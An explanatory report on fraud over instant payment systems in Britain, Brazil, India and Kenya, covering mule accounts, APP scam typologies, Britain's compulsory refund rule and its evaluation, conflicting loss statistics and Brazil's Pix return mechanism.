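# How scams spread across instant payment systems, and what AI adds

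## Instant payments, scams and mule accounts: the basics

An instant payment system is a network that credits the recipient's account within seconds, at any hour, usually with no right to reverse the payment. Households and businesses in more than 100 jurisdictions can use one, according to *Fast payments*, a 2024 article from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. Authorities have mostly promoted these systems as a cheap replacement for cash, cheques and slow bank transfers, and a very large number of people have adopted them.

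Criminals also use instant payments. Typically, someone tricks a victim into sending money to a mule account, which receives stolen money and passes it on. These accounts are often rented out by their holders or opened under false identities. Faster Payments in Britain, Pix in Brazil, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI) in India and M-Pesa in Kenya show how this works under very different conditions.

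### How an instant payment travels

Suppose someone in Britain sends £50 to a friend. The payer opens a banking app, enters the friend's sort code (six digits that identify the bank) and account number, and approves the payment. Monzo's *how do bank payments work* (2016), a British bank's explanation for its customers, follows the £50 from there:

1. The payer's bank, or sending bank, puts a hold on £50 and sends a message to the central system, which a company named VocaLink runs.
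2. The central system forwards the message to the friend's bank, the receiving bank, which checks whether it can accept the payment.
3. If it can, the receiving bank credits the friend's account and returns an acknowledgement.
4. The central system relays the acknowledgement to the sending bank, which lifts the hold and debits the payer.

In 2016 Monzo complained that some major banks took hours to process payments and didn't process them at weekends. Processing has since improved. The sending bank now learns from the central system within 15 seconds whether the receiving bank has accepted the payment, according to *Types of Faster Payment transactions*, a guide from Pay.UK, which operates Faster Payments. The recipient can still sometimes wait up to two hours for the money.

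So far the banks have exchanged only messages. They settle up afterwards, and only for the difference. If one bank's customers sent £10 million to another's and received £9 million back, the first bank pays £1 million. BIS's *How do fast payment systems work?* uses the term "deferred net settlement" for this. The money moves through accounts at the Bank of England, and Pay.UK's *Faster Payments System Principles* (2026) requires every firm that settles directly to have one. The delay before settlement doesn't help a victim, because the receiving bank has already made the money available to its customer.

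Instant payment systems elsewhere are set up differently, though they look much the same to the person who gets paid. Brazil's central bank runs the settlement system for Pix. In India, the payer's app often belongs to a technology company, which passes the order to the payer's bank. An ordinary M-Pesa transfer doesn't go through a bank. Safaricom, a telephone company, keeps both people's accounts and changes two entries in its own ledger.

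Speed helps a thief because victims usually need time to realise what has happened. A transfer that arrived the next morning gave them an evening to have doubts and ring the bank. Finality helps because the bank can't cancel a payment once it has gone through. It has to ask the receiving bank what is left in the account, which is often nothing. Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2025), the central bank's management report on Pix, includes a diagram of the usual pattern, in which the money goes from the victim to a fraudster at a second bank, then to mule accounts at other banks, and some of it to sellers who accepted it in good faith. Each transfer takes seconds, and taking the money back from an honest seller only shifts the loss to them.

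Card payments give the buyer more protection than instant transfers do. If a shop never delivers, the cardholder can dispute the charge and the card issuer can pull the money back from the shop's bank, a procedure called a chargeback. India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, noted in *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) that merchant payments typically carry a chargeback right, while transfers between accounts have nothing comparable. It also pointed out that banks and payment companies vet merchants before letting them take payments. A thief therefore has to pass as a shop to take card payments, but needs only an account to receive an instant transfer.

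### Authorised and unauthorised fraud

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks the victim into sending money. "Push" means the payer starts the payment, whereas in a direct debit the payee pulls it. For example, a man phones a woman, claims to work in her bank's fraud department and tells her that thieves have got into her account. She moves her savings to the "safe account" he gives her. She passes every security check because she really is the customer.

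Unauthorised fraud is a payment the account holder never consented to. A common route is the SIM swap, in which a criminal gets a victim's phone number moved to a SIM card they control. The victim's phone loses signal, and the bank's one-time codes go to the criminal, who uses them to empty the account.

The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), the British rulebook on refunds, further divides APP fraud into two types. In the first, victims mean to pay one person but pay another, as when a criminal swaps the account details on a builder's invoice. In the second, they pay the person they meant to pay but are deceived about what the money is for, as with a fake investment. If someone pays a genuine supplier and gets a defective kitchen, the regulator treats it as a civil dispute, not fraud.

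Some cases fall in between. A victim may be tricked into reading a security code to a caller, who then makes the transfer. Since the British definition depends on the customer authorising the payment, this would normally count as unauthorised.

The two kinds of fraud need mostly different defences. Passwords, codes and registered devices check that the right person is paying, which doesn't stop APP fraud because the victim makes the payment. The distinction also determines who bears the loss. Indian rules, for instance, limit a customer's liability for unauthorised electronic transactions but provide much less for people who approved the payment themselves. Britain has required payment firms to refund most APP fraud victims since October 2024.

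### The four steps of a scam

A scam that runs over an instant payment system needs contact, persuasion, payment and cash-out.

Contact means reaching people by phone, text, advertisement or social media. It costs little per person, and most attempts fail. Persuasion is slower, since a caller may have to keep a frightened person on the line for hours. In a SIM swap, the person who needs persuading may be a phone company employee. Payment is the moment the victim approves the transfer, and it is the bank's best chance to interrupt. For example, a name check can display the recipient's real name, or compare it with the name the payer entered, before the money is sent. Cash-out is when stolen money leaves the payment system as cash, cryptocurrency, goods or a foreign transfer, typically after passing through several mule accounts.

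The Reserve Bank of India lists bogus call centres, impersonation with deepfakes and networks of mule accounts among current tactics, which roughly correspond to contact, persuasion and cash-out. Generative AI has an obvious use in contact and persuasion, which consist largely of talk and text. Its use in cash-out is less obvious, because people still have to hold the accounts and collect the money. This could greatly limit what AI adds. If a gang can find a hundred people willing to pay but has mule accounts for only ten, cheaper phone calls will not increase the amount it can collect.

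### Four systems compared

India counts large numbers in lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million), so a lakh crore is a trillion. The dollar values below use rounded exchange rates of ₹90, R$5.5 and KSh 130 to the dollar. The volumes come from Pay.UK's *Annual summary of payment statistics 2025* (2026), Banco Central do Brasil, the Reserve Bank of India's *Payment System Report, December 2025* (2026) and Safaricom's annual results, published through the NSE, Nairobi's stock exchange.

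| | Faster Payments (Britain) | Pix (Brazil) | UPI (India) | M-Pesa (Kenya) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2008 | 2020 | 2016 | 2007 |
| Operator | Pay.UK | Banco Central do Brasil | National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) | Safaricom |
| Payments in a year | 5.55 billion, worth £4.84 trillion (2025) | 79.8 billion, worth R$35.3 trillion, or $6.4 trillion (2025) | 228 billion, worth ₹300 lakh crore, or $3.3 trillion (2025) | 46.4 billion, worth KSh 41.7 trillion, or $320 billion (year to March 2026) |
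| How a payee is identified | Sort code and account number | A "key" (phone number, email, tax number or random code) or QR code | UPI ID, phone number or QR code | Phone number or merchant number |
| Who may hold an account | Customers of banks and payment firms, after identity checks | People and firms with a Brazilian tax number | Holders of a linked bank account or certain wallets | People with a Safaricom SIM registered to an identity document |
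| How cash leaves | Cash machines, branches | Cash machines, branches, shops | Cash machines, branches | Agents, cash machines |

UPI keeps growing. It carried 24.72 billion payments worth ₹31.13 lakh crore (about $350 billion) in November 2026, according to *Festive cheer* (2026), a report on NPCI data by the Indian news agency IANS.

The systems look less alike when compared by average payment, which is £872 on Faster Payments, about R$440 ($80) on Pix, ₹1,313 ($15) on UPI and about KSh 900 ($7) on M-Pesa. These averages are a little misleading, since large transfers between companies raise the Pix figure and 71% of Pix payments are for R$100 or less. Still, a fraud check that costs a few pence is trivial on a typical British transfer but could be a serious expense on a Kenyan one.

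Cash-out differs as well. In Brazil, Pix Saque lets an account holder withdraw cash at a shop, and Pix Troco lets a customer pay more than the price of the goods and take the difference in notes. Kenya has gone much further. Mobile money there runs on agents, mostly small shopkeepers, who swap cash for electronic money and back. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Mobile Payments* counts 621,389 active agents across all providers in March 2026, and KSh 693 billion ($5.3 billion) passing through their hands that month. (The agent count had been 507,383 in February. That looks more like a change in the counting than a hiring spree.)

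Mobile money accounts are also plentiful in Kenya. ITWeb Africa's *Safaricom service revenue soars to $3.2bn* reports 41 million active M-Pesa customers, while the central bank records 91.4 million registered mobile money accounts across all providers, well above the country's population. Many of those accounts must be spare or dormant.

### Copied, pushed out or invented twice

A fraud typology is a recurring type of scam, defined by its pretext, how the scammer reaches victims and how they take the money. In one example, the scammer calls the victim and pretends to be from their bank's fraud department. The same typology could turn up in both Britain and India for several reasons.

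Diffusion is the spread of a typology from one country or payment system to another, as criminals move, sell their tools or copy what they read about. Displacement is a shift of fraud to another payment route, victim group or method because the old one became harder. Independent invention means that criminals in two places develop the same idea separately, which is quite likely when the idea is simple and the payment systems have similar weaknesses. More than one explanation can apply. For example, a crackdown at home may push a gang abroad, and the gang takes its methods with it.

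Researchers can start to trace a scam's spread by comparing when it first appeared in each country. If it was common in one country for two years before anyone saw it in another, diffusion becomes plausible. But researchers can only date the first report. If a police force adds "fake courier" to its complaint form in March, its first recorded case will date from March, though the scam may have begun earlier.

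Finding the same crews or tools in both places is much stronger evidence that a scam spread from one to the other. This evidence can come from arrests or from shared software, phone numbers or mule accounts. Similar scripts are weaker evidence, because scammers can independently arrive at useful tactics such as claiming to be in a hurry. A shared detail that serves no purpose, such as a copied mistake, is better evidence because two groups are unlikely to come up with it separately.

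Fraud may have been displaced if it rises on one route just after a control is introduced on another, but testing this requires a comparison with a place that did not introduce the control. If a country caps night-time transfers in October and card fraud jumps in November, the cap may have caused the jump. It probably did not if card fraud also jumped in a neighbouring country without a cap.

In April 2026 the Reserve Bank of India credited banks' security measures with making account takeover "negligible", and reported that most fraud was now APP fraud. It is not a neutral judge of those measures, since banks took them under its guidance. Its account is consistent with displacement, in which criminals who could no longer break into accounts started persuading people to pay them instead. But APP fraud may simply have grown until other kinds of fraud looked small by comparison. Telling these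 explanations apart would require yearly counts of account takeover and APP fraud, compared with the dates when the controls were introduced.

People often forget that fraud can rise simply because a payment system grows. Banco Central do Brasil reports that fraudsters increasingly use Pix, and attributes this to the system's popularity and efficiency. Pix payments rose from 9.4 billion in 2021 to 79.8 billion in 2025. That eightfold rise would bring more fraud even if no scammer had moved to Pix from elsewhere or copied another scammer, so the rate of fraud per payment is far more informative than the total.

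### Why loss figures do not line up

It would be convenient to rank the four countries by money lost. The published totals do not allow it, because they count different things.

India's best-known total comes from a national cybercrime portal, which recorded 28 lakh (2.8 million) complaints of fraud worth ₹22,931 crore ($2.5 billion) in 2025. These complaints include mistakes and exaggerations, and leave out victims who did not complain. The total also covers digital payments in general, not just UPI, and differs from other official Indian totals. British figures on refunds start from claims too, but the sending bank gathers evidence and decides whether each one qualifies.

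The Indian and British figures also cover different losses. Some victims move money to their own accounts at a cryptocurrency exchange and then pay a fraudster in cryptocurrency. The Indian total includes these losses if victims report them to the portal, but the British refund rule does not cover them. The British rule also excludes international payments. One British claim may include several payments, so dividing the number of claims by the number of payments gives a meaningless rate.

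Refunds probably also affect how much fraud is reported. Victims have a good reason to report a scam if they expect their money back, and may otherwise keep quiet about it. A country that introduces refunds could therefore see reported fraud rise while actual fraud stays flat.

Scam figures also depend on whether cases are counted by the date of the scam or the date of the claim. British victims have up to 13 months after the last payment to claim, so a scam from November 2025 that the victim reports in November 2026 could count towards either year. Counting by scam date makes the latest months look better than they were, because many victims have not yet claimed. Counting by claim date makes the effect of a new rule harder to see, because victims continue to claim for older scams after it starts. Victims of scams from the last days of 2025 can still claim in January 2027, so the British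 count for 2025 by scam date is not yet final.

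## Britain's Faster Payments and the rule that banks must refund victims

Some British banks refunded scam victims years before they had to. In 2019 the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) brought together banks and consumer groups, who wrote a voluntary code called the Contingent Reimbursement Model. Banks that signed it promised to look for scams, warn their customers and refund victims unless an exception applied, such as when the customer had paid too little attention to a warning. Customers who disagreed with their bank could go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms.

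By 2022 the code covered about 90% of relevant transactions, but a victim's chance of a refund still depended on their bank. In 2023 signatories refunded 68% of the money their customers lost to APP fraud and other firms refunded 17%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026). The 17% excludes TSB, which never signed but ran its own refund guarantee. With TSB it is 48%. Signatories also differed considerably in how they applied the code. The bank that held the mule account generally paid nothing, so it had little financial reason to find and close such accounts.

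Parliament then required the PSR, in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, to make refunds compulsory. The rule took effect on 7 October 2024.

### What the rule requires

The requirement protects only individuals, charities with an annual income below £1 million, and microenterprises (businesses with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million). It applies to nearly every firm whose British accounts can send or receive Faster Payments, including small firms that connect through a bigger bank. The PSR's *APP scams reimbursement consolidated policy statement* (2025) describes substantially the same requirements for CHAPS, the system for large same-day payments, whose rules the Bank of England maintains.

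The sending bank must normally refund the victim within five business days, though it can stop the clock while it waits for information. The receiving bank then pays the sending bank half of the refund. Several limits apply:

- The cap is £85,000 per claim. The PSR had earlier confirmed a much higher one of £415,000, equal to the ombudsman's maximum award, as The Paypers' *PSR bolsters UK consumer protection against APP fraud* reported. The lower cap still covers more than 99% of reimbursable claims and more than 95% of their value.
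- The sending bank may deduct an excess of up to £100 from each claim.
- The victim must claim within 13 months of the last payment.
- The victim must meet a standard of caution. Customers should pay attention to warnings, report a suspected scam promptly, answer the bank's questions and agree to a police report if the bank wants one.

Customers fail the caution test only if they are grossly negligent, according to *The PSR's final decision on fighting APP scams has landed*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters. Gross negligence is much worse than ordinary carelessness. Banks cannot apply the test or the excess to customers whose vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves.

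The rule does not cover payments abroad, disputes with a trader, transfers to a victim's own cryptocurrency account, or payments for unlawful purposes. It also normally excludes transfers between two customers of the same bank, because the bank moves the money on its own books without using Faster Payments.

### One claim for £10,000

Suppose a woman sees a camper van advertised online and sends the seller £10,000 on Monday 2 March 2026. The van does not exist, and the seller's account, at another bank, belongs to a money mule. She realises on Friday and tells her bank, which has until the following Friday to decide whether to refund her.

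Her bank accepts the claim, deducts the £100 excess and pays her £9,900. It then collects £4,950 from the bank that held the mule account. Small changes to the story alter the result:

| What happened | Refund the rule requires | Cost to each bank |
|---|---|---|
| The bank deducts the £100 excess | £9,900 | £4,950 |
| Her vulnerability made her easier to deceive | £10,000 | £5,000 |
| She was grossly negligent | Nothing | Nothing |
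| She claimed 14 months after her last payment | Nothing | Nothing |
| She sent the money to her own cryptocurrency account, then on to the thief | Nothing | Nothing |
| The mule banked at the same bank as she did | Nothing | Nothing |

Banks may refund more than the rule requires, and some do. Banks that had signed the old code refunded 37% of the value of claims above the £85,000 cap.

The banks may also recover some of the money from the mule account, but usually they don't. Frontier found that sending banks recovered 16% of the value of reimbursable claims, and recovered nothing in 72% of them. Recovery therefore does little to reduce the banks' bill, and they save money mainly by preventing scams. The £4,950 bill gives the receiving bank in this example a reason to check who opened that account.

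### Did fraud fall?

The PSR hired Frontier, an economics consultancy, to evaluate the policy, and Frontier published its findings in July 2026. It asked 23 payment firms for monthly data and used data from 19 of them, which carry 95% of Faster Payments volume, to measure the trend in losses. It then scaled the results up to the whole market. Frontier also interviewed 25 firms and other organisations and received 15 survey responses.

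Frontier compared April to December 2023 with the first twelve months of the rule, October 2024 to September 2025. It left out the nine months between them because the PSR had published its final policy in December 2023 and banks might have been preparing. It dated each scam by the day of the payment and counted a loss only if the victim reported it within six months, so that late claims would not distort the comparison. It also adjusted for the season, since losses peak every summer.

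On this basis, losses fell by 21%, or £73 million a year, after the rule took effect. Losses per £1 million sent fell by a larger proportion, from £181 to £116, because people were sending more money. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, but rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly because of scams involving small sums.

Frontier could show that fraud was lower afterwards, but not how much of the fall was due to the rule, because the rule reached every firm at the same time and left no control group. Losses were already falling before any bank had to refund anyone under the new rule. Plenitude's *Final APP Scam Performance Data Released by PSR*, a consultancy's summary of regulatory data, gives losses of £145 million in the first half of 2024, down 18% on a year earlier. Banks' preparations for October could explain that decline, but it could also be unrelated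 to the rule. During the same period, the authorities extended name checks to more firms and gave banks longer to hold suspicious payments.

The pattern across firms is better evidence. Before the rule, the worst receiving firms took in 25 to 40 times as much fraud, relative to their payments, as the best. The worst firms therefore had the most to lose from paying half of every refund. The five worst cut their inbound fraud rate by 52% to 94%, while the five best cut theirs by at most 23% and some did not improve. Among sending firms, fraud rates fell by 43% to 88% at the five worst, while changes at the five best ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise.

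Some of that would have happened anyway. Among the five firms with the highest fraud rate in any nine-month period, some will have had a bad run and will improve without help. Firms with weak controls also had easy improvements left to make, and other regulators were pressing for them. But the interviews also suggest that the rule helped. One firm outside the old code said its chief executive had ordered a review of fraud controls because of the rule, which it called "the main driver behind the investment". Its losses were around 50% below forecast. Signatories of the old code mostly said the rule had sped up work they were already doing, especially on mule accounts.

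The rule probably reduced fraud at the firms that had been worst at stopping it. The size of the national effect is much less certain. It could be larger than 21%, because Frontier assumed that fraud would otherwise have stayed at its 2023 level, even though online payments were growing and scammers were getting better tools, including AI. BioCatch, which has a commercial interest because it sells fraud detection software, counted 62% more scam attempts in 2025 at nine British financial institutions.

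The cost estimate is even less certain. Based on reports from 17 firms, Frontier estimated that the policy added £44 million to £56 million a year to firms' spending on prevention, claims handling and compliance. Total refunds did not change, because banks refunded a larger share of a smaller total loss. The £73 million saving therefore went to customers, and the banks paid for the controls.

Subtracting the costs leaves a benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. Frontier also tested two other assumptions. If scams that take longer to come to light fell as much as the others, the benefit would be £18 million higher. If the rule caused the whole rise in scam payments abroad, it would be £39 million lower. Applying both assumptions gives a result between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier still thinks the true figure is positive, because fraud would probably have grown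 without the rule. That is reasonable, but the financial case for the policy then depends on growth that nobody observed. The estimate also gives no value to the distress that victims avoided.

### Why the banks' own figures went up

The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, came out three weeks before Frontier's report and seemed to contradict it. UK Finance put APP losses at £576.4 million in 2025, up 19% in a year, and cases at 248,070, up 7% and the most on record.

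| Type of scam | Losses in 2023 | Losses in 2024 | Losses in 2025 | Share returned, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | £107.8m | £158.1m | £221.5m | 48% |
| Purchase | £85.9m | £98.7m | £118.1m | 78% |
| Advance fee | £31.3m | £35.3m | £58.4m | 60% |
| Posing as police or bank staff | £78.9m | £67.9m | £55.5m | 80% |
| Invoice and mandate | £50.3m | £43.1m | £41.3m | 48% |
| Romance | £36.5m | £31.8m | £39.2m | 67% |
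| Posing as another organisation | £57.3m | £37.2m | £36.9m | 80% |
| Posing as a company's chief executive | £11.6m | £11.9m | £5.6m | 20% |
| All APP fraud | £459.7m | £484.0m | £576.4m | 61% |

(In a purchase scam the goods never arrive. In an advance fee scam the victim pays a fee or deposit to release something larger, such as a prize or an inheritance.)

Scams that divert a payment from its intended recipient mostly shrank. The growth came from scams in which victims pay the person they mean to pay, but that person is a fraudster. Checking the recipient's name does little against these scams, and banks struggle to dissuade victims who believe in the investment or the romance.

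UK Finance counts a loss when the bank closes the case, whereas Frontier counts it on the day of the payment, so UK Finance's 2025 total includes older scams. This matters most for investment scams, which account for about two-thirds of the 2025 increase. One firm that represents victims told Frontier that its clients took 18 months on average to report investment scams. They may be slower than most victims, but it is undisputed that the delay is long.

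UK Finance's figures also cover larger businesses and payments abroad. To check its own data, Frontier counted scams by the date of the claim and left out investment scams. The resulting levels and trends were broadly in line with UK Finance's.

That explains most of the contradiction. Without investment scams, UK Finance's total was nearly flat, at £351.9 million in 2023 and £354.9 million in 2025, whereas Frontier found a 21% fall. Scam payments abroad, which Frontier leaves out, grew by £44 million over the same period and explain part of the gap. Romance scams that came to light late may explain some more. Frontier's figure also includes only the investment scams that victims noticed and reported within six months, so it is a poor guide to the largest category of loss.

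Newer figures are harder to explain by delay. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), which covers UK Finance's data for the first half of 2026, gives APP losses of £316 million, up 22% on a year earlier. Cases rose 25% to 138,345, with an average loss of about £2,300. Around 69% were purchase scams, which victims usually notice quite soon because the goods don't arrive. A year earlier, cases had fallen by 8%, according to PYMNTS's *Authorized Push Payment Fraud Losses in UK Rise 12%* (2025).

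Frontier's data end in September 2025, when the number of scam payments was already rising again. The rule may have brought a single large improvement as the weakest firms caught up, after which fraud resumed growing from a lower base. Or much of the fall may have been temporary. Counts by payment date for 2026 would help show which explanation is right, but they need another year or so to be complete.

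### Why refunds are 88%, 65% and 61%

People quote three different refund rates for British APP fraud, and each divides the money returned by a different total.

| Rate | Calculated by | Money returned as a share of | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | PSR | Claims that banks accepted as reimbursable | October 2024 to March 2026 |
| 65% | Frontier Economics | All confirmed APP fraud by consumers' Faster Payments, including many losses outside the rule | January to September 2025 |
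| 61% | PSR, from UK Finance data | Personal customers' APP losses by every payment route | 2024 |

The 88% comes from the PSR's dashboard. The latest update, PSR (2026), reports that banks returned £316 million in the rule's first 18 months, which matches the £316 million lost in the first half of 2026 only by coincidence. Victims submitted about 438,300 claims in those 18 months, and banks treated 301,500 as reimbursable. The 88% therefore excludes nearly a third of claims. Some of those were ordinary disputes with a trader, but others were real scams that the rule does not cover. This makes the 88% a poor guide to whether a bank will accept a claim, though it is a good guide to what happens afterwards.

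Frontier's 65% is closer to what a typical victim of a domestic scam can expect. Frontier's comparable figure from before the rule was 54%.

The 61% mostly describes the time before the rule, as the PSR uses it only as a rough benchmark. The same calculation gives 68% for 2023 and 64% for 2025, so on UK Finance's figures personal customers got back a smaller share in 2025, after the rule, than in 2023. The mix of scams explains much of this. Investment scams rose from 26% of personal losses in 2023 to 41% in 2025, and less than half of that money came back. But in purchase scams, the share returned to personal customers rose from 67% to 80%.

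Refund rates vary widely between banks. Frontier found that after the rule took effect, firms that had signed the old code refunded between 48% and 94% of losses, and the rest between 21% and 45%. Some of the gap comes from poor record-keeping and from customers who lose money in ways the rule excludes, such as cryptocurrency. But banks also handle claims differently. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims for lack of caution, while others rejected none. Firms identified anywhere from 2% to 38% of claimants as vulnerable.

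### Where else the fraud may have gone

If banks get better at stopping the payments they have to refund, criminals have a reason to use other kinds. Three kinds that the rule doesn't cover have grown quickly.

Frontier estimates that personal customers lost £21 million to scams involving payments abroad in 2023 and £60 million in 2025. These losses had been fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, which strengthens the suspicion that the refund rule pushed criminals abroad. But UK Finance's totals for all customers rose from £25.9 million in 2023 to £49.9 million in 2024 and £69.6 million in 2025, so more than half of the increase came in 2024, when the rule was in force for only the last twelve weeks. UK Finance also records losses some time after the payments are made, so many of the payments behind the 2024 total must have been made even earlier. The rule itself could not have pushed criminals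 abroad before it took effect, though banks that tightened their controls in advance could have.

Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million between 2023 and 2025. Frontier scaled these figures up from 13 firms with 56% of Faster Payments volume, so they are rough estimates. The payments had been climbing steadily since the second quarter of 2023, well before the PSR finalised the rule, and cryptocurrency was also becoming more popular. Most firms include these payments in their ordinary APP figures, so the 21% fall Frontier reports already accounts for most of any fraud that moved to cryptocurrency, which counts in the rule's favour.

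The third kind is the transfer between two accounts at the same bank. UK Finance counted 4,868 of these scam payments in 2024 and 17,959 in 2025. Their total value rose much less, from £6.7 million to £9.2 million, so the average payment fell from about £1,380 to £510. A gang that recruits mules at its victims' own banks could produce this pattern, and so could one large bank that changed how it classified small payments. The count has changed sharply before, falling from 3,358 in 2021 to 1,242 in 2022.

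None of this proves that the rule displaced fraud, because each route has another plausible reason for growing, and nobody has compared Britain with a similar country that had no such rule. The case for displacement would be much stronger if the banks that cut domestic fraud most also saw the steepest rise in scam payments abroad.

The people Frontier interviewed mostly believed that some displacement had happened, and they are probably right. But it was only partial, because even if the rule caused the entire £39 million rise in payments abroad, that is about half of the £73 million fall at home. Faster Payments remained the main route by far, accounting for £460.9 million of the 2025 losses UK Finance reported. There is no clear sign that criminals went back to breaking into accounts, since unauthorised losses fell 5% in 2025 to £703.4 million.

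### Do refunds make people careless?

The standard objection to compulsory refunds is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the cost. A customer who expects a refund might ignore a warning about a suspiciously cheap phone. Another might send money to a friend, falsely report a scam and split the refund.

The rejection figures show little sign of either. Over the first 18 months, banks rejected 3% of claims for lack of caution, and in the first quarter of 2026 they rejected 2%, about 1,700 claims. They rejected 0.2% of claims as false, or 0.5% by value. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that the PSR found no evidence of significant moral hazard.

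These rejection figures are limited evidence of how often customers are careless or make false claims, because they count only the cases that banks could prove. Banks told Frontier that the caution test is hard to use even when they think a customer was reckless, and a few suspected more false claims than they could prove. If banks stopped trying to prove such cases, the rejection rate would fall even if customers were no more careful.

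In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew that the policy existed, and only half of APP fraud victims asked for a refund. People who have never heard of the rule are unlikely to become reckless because of it. However, the survey took place three months after the rule took effect, and awareness may have grown since. Low awareness is also weaker evidence against false claims, because the people most likely to make them are also the most likely to have read the rules.

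The 2026 rise in purchase scams is consistent with buyers becoming less careful, but also with an increase in fake sellers for other reasons. More sellers would take the money and vanish in either case. So far, any moral hazard seems to have been too small to show up in the data, though the data would miss a moderate amount of it.

Banks face a moral hazard of their own, which gets less attention. The sending bank decides the claim but the receiving bank pays half, so a large bank can avoid the cost of an investigation while another firm covers half the refund. Some of Frontier's interviewees said that large banks were reluctant to investigate low-value claims that smaller receiving firms wanted to examine before paying.

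### Who else should pay?

Banks complain that they alone must refund victims, while the companies whose services scammers use to find them pay nothing. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, traced 66% of APP cases and 32% of losses in 2025 to online sources, and 17% of cases and 28% of losses to telephone networks. In the first half of 2026, the online share of cases was 58%. UK Finance wants Ofcom, the communications regulator, to impose tougher duties on platforms that carry high-risk advertising. It also wants online marketplaces to verify sellers and offer secure payment, and technology and telecoms firms to help pay for prevention. The consumer group Which?, which often criticises banks, joined UK Finance in writing to the government about the issue.

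The origin figures depend on what victims tell their banks, and banks could not establish the source of 24% of losses in 2025. The argument still has some merit. In one trial, a major platform detected 30% more fraudulent adverts when UK Finance shared intelligence with it. Bank controls apply later, when the scammer may have spent weeks convincing the victim.

The complaint only partly excuses the banks, however, because a scam needs a mule account as well as an advert, and only a bank or payment firm can open or close one. The large falls at the worst receiving firms suggest that some had neglected this job until it cost them money. Making platforms pay might likewise lead them to check their advertisers more carefully, and some other countries have put duties on them.

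The PSR has no such step on its agenda, but it plans to collect more evidence. Its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation for December 2026, including a proposal for annual data on the platforms and services that scammers use most. The PSR also plans to consult on claims that banks cannot resolve within 35 business days, and on guidance about caution, civil disputes and payments between a customer's own accounts. Another item is "returns from investment", presumably the small payouts that fake funds make to keep victims paying in.

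Under the 13-month limit, a victim who takes 18 months to discover that a fund was fake will be too late to claim, unless they were still paying into it. Frontier's evaluation could not measure how many victims the limit shuts out, because its data end before November 2025, when the first payments under the rule reached the limit. The PSR said it would discuss the limit and the treatment of some investment scams with banks and consumer groups over the summer. It expects to publish its decision in May 2027, and any changes would take effect within six months.

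## Brazil's Pix: tracing and returning stolen money

Brazil has no general rule like Britain's that makes banks refund scam victims. Victims can sue their bank and sometimes win, but most rely on MED, Pix's Special Return Mechanism. Under MED, banks freeze money that a customer reports as stolen and return what they recover. They don't make up any shortfall from their own funds, so victims get nothing if their money has already been withdrawn as cash.

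A Brazilian victim's chances of recovering stolen money depend on how quickly banks can trace it. Until recently, banks traced it only to the first account it reached. This returned an average of 9.3% of the value that customers disputed in 2025, according to *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025), Banco Central do Brasil's slides for banks on the mechanism's redesign. Since May 2026, banks have been able to trace the money through later accounts too.

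### Five scams and what Pix changed

When Pix launched in November 2020, Brazilian criminals were already running some version of all five scams that people now associate with it.

Hijacked WhatsApp accounts were a common complaint by the late 2010s. A criminal persuades someone to read out the six-digit code that WhatsApp sends when an account moves to a new phone, then uses it to take over the account and ask the owner's family and friends for an urgent loan. Other criminals copy a stranger's photo and write to the stranger's relatives from a "new number". Before Pix, anyone who agreed to help had to make a bank transfer, which worked only on business days, or pay a boleto, a payment slip with a barcode. Now they can pay on a Saturday night, and the money can pass through three accounts before the real owner sees the messages.

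The fake bank call centre scam, which often uses a story about a suspicious purchase, is also older than Pix. In one common earlier version, the caller got the customer's PIN over the phone and sent a motorcycle courier to collect the card "for inspection". With Pix, the customer sends the money directly, perhaps believing that the transfer will cancel the purchase. The gang no longer needs the courier, who was probably the member most likely to get arrested.

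Remote control of the victim's phone is the closest thing to a new scam. Brazilian criminals had long used malware to take over computers during online banking sessions, and they turned to phones as banking moved there. From about 2021, banks were warning customers about the "phantom hand" (*mão fantasma*), in which a caller talks the victim into installing a remote access app and then uses it to operate the victim's banking app. In 2021, the security company Check Point described PixStealer, an Android program written to empty accounts through Pix.

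Fake shops used to collect by boleto or card. The main change for them was that shoppers got used to paying businesses by Pix. According to Banco Central do Brasil, payments from a person to a business rose from 6% of Pix payments in 2020 to 43% in 2025, while payments between people fell from 85% to 44%. A shop that asks for Pix now looks normal, and a buyer who pays that way gives up the chargeback a card would have provided.

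Robbers and kidnappers had been forcing people to hand over bank money for decades before Pix. Brazilians call the quick version *sequestro relâmpago* (lightning kidnapping), and Congress made it a specific offence in 2009. Kidnappers used to drive their victims from one cash machine to another, and each machine limited how much they could withdraw. With Pix, they could make the victim send the whole balance from the car. Reports of such kidnappings in 2021 helped push the central bank to limit transfers at night.

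### How many cases, and how much money

The best count by type comes from Febraban, the federation of Brazilian banks, which ranked the scams that customers reported to banks in 2024. Hijacked or cloned WhatsApp accounts drew the most complaints, about 153,000, followed by fake sales with 150,000, fake call centres with 105,000 and the phantom hand with only about 5,000. The ranking leaves out robbery and covers every means of payment, so some of these victims paid by boleto or card. Because it counts complaints rather than money lost, a phantom hand scam that empties an account counts the same as a fake shop that takes the price of a pair of shoes.

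Estimates of the money lost to fraud through Pix differ by almost a factor of two. Febraban estimated that bank customers lost R$10.1 billion ($1.8 billion) to fraud of all kinds in 2024, including R$2.7 billion ($490 million) through Pix, where losses rose 43% in a year. A widely reported central bank figure for Pix alone is about R$4.9 billion ($890 million), up 70%. The central bank sees disputes from every institution in Pix, including many payment firms outside Febraban, which probably explains much of the gap. Some disputed payments also turn out not to be fraud.

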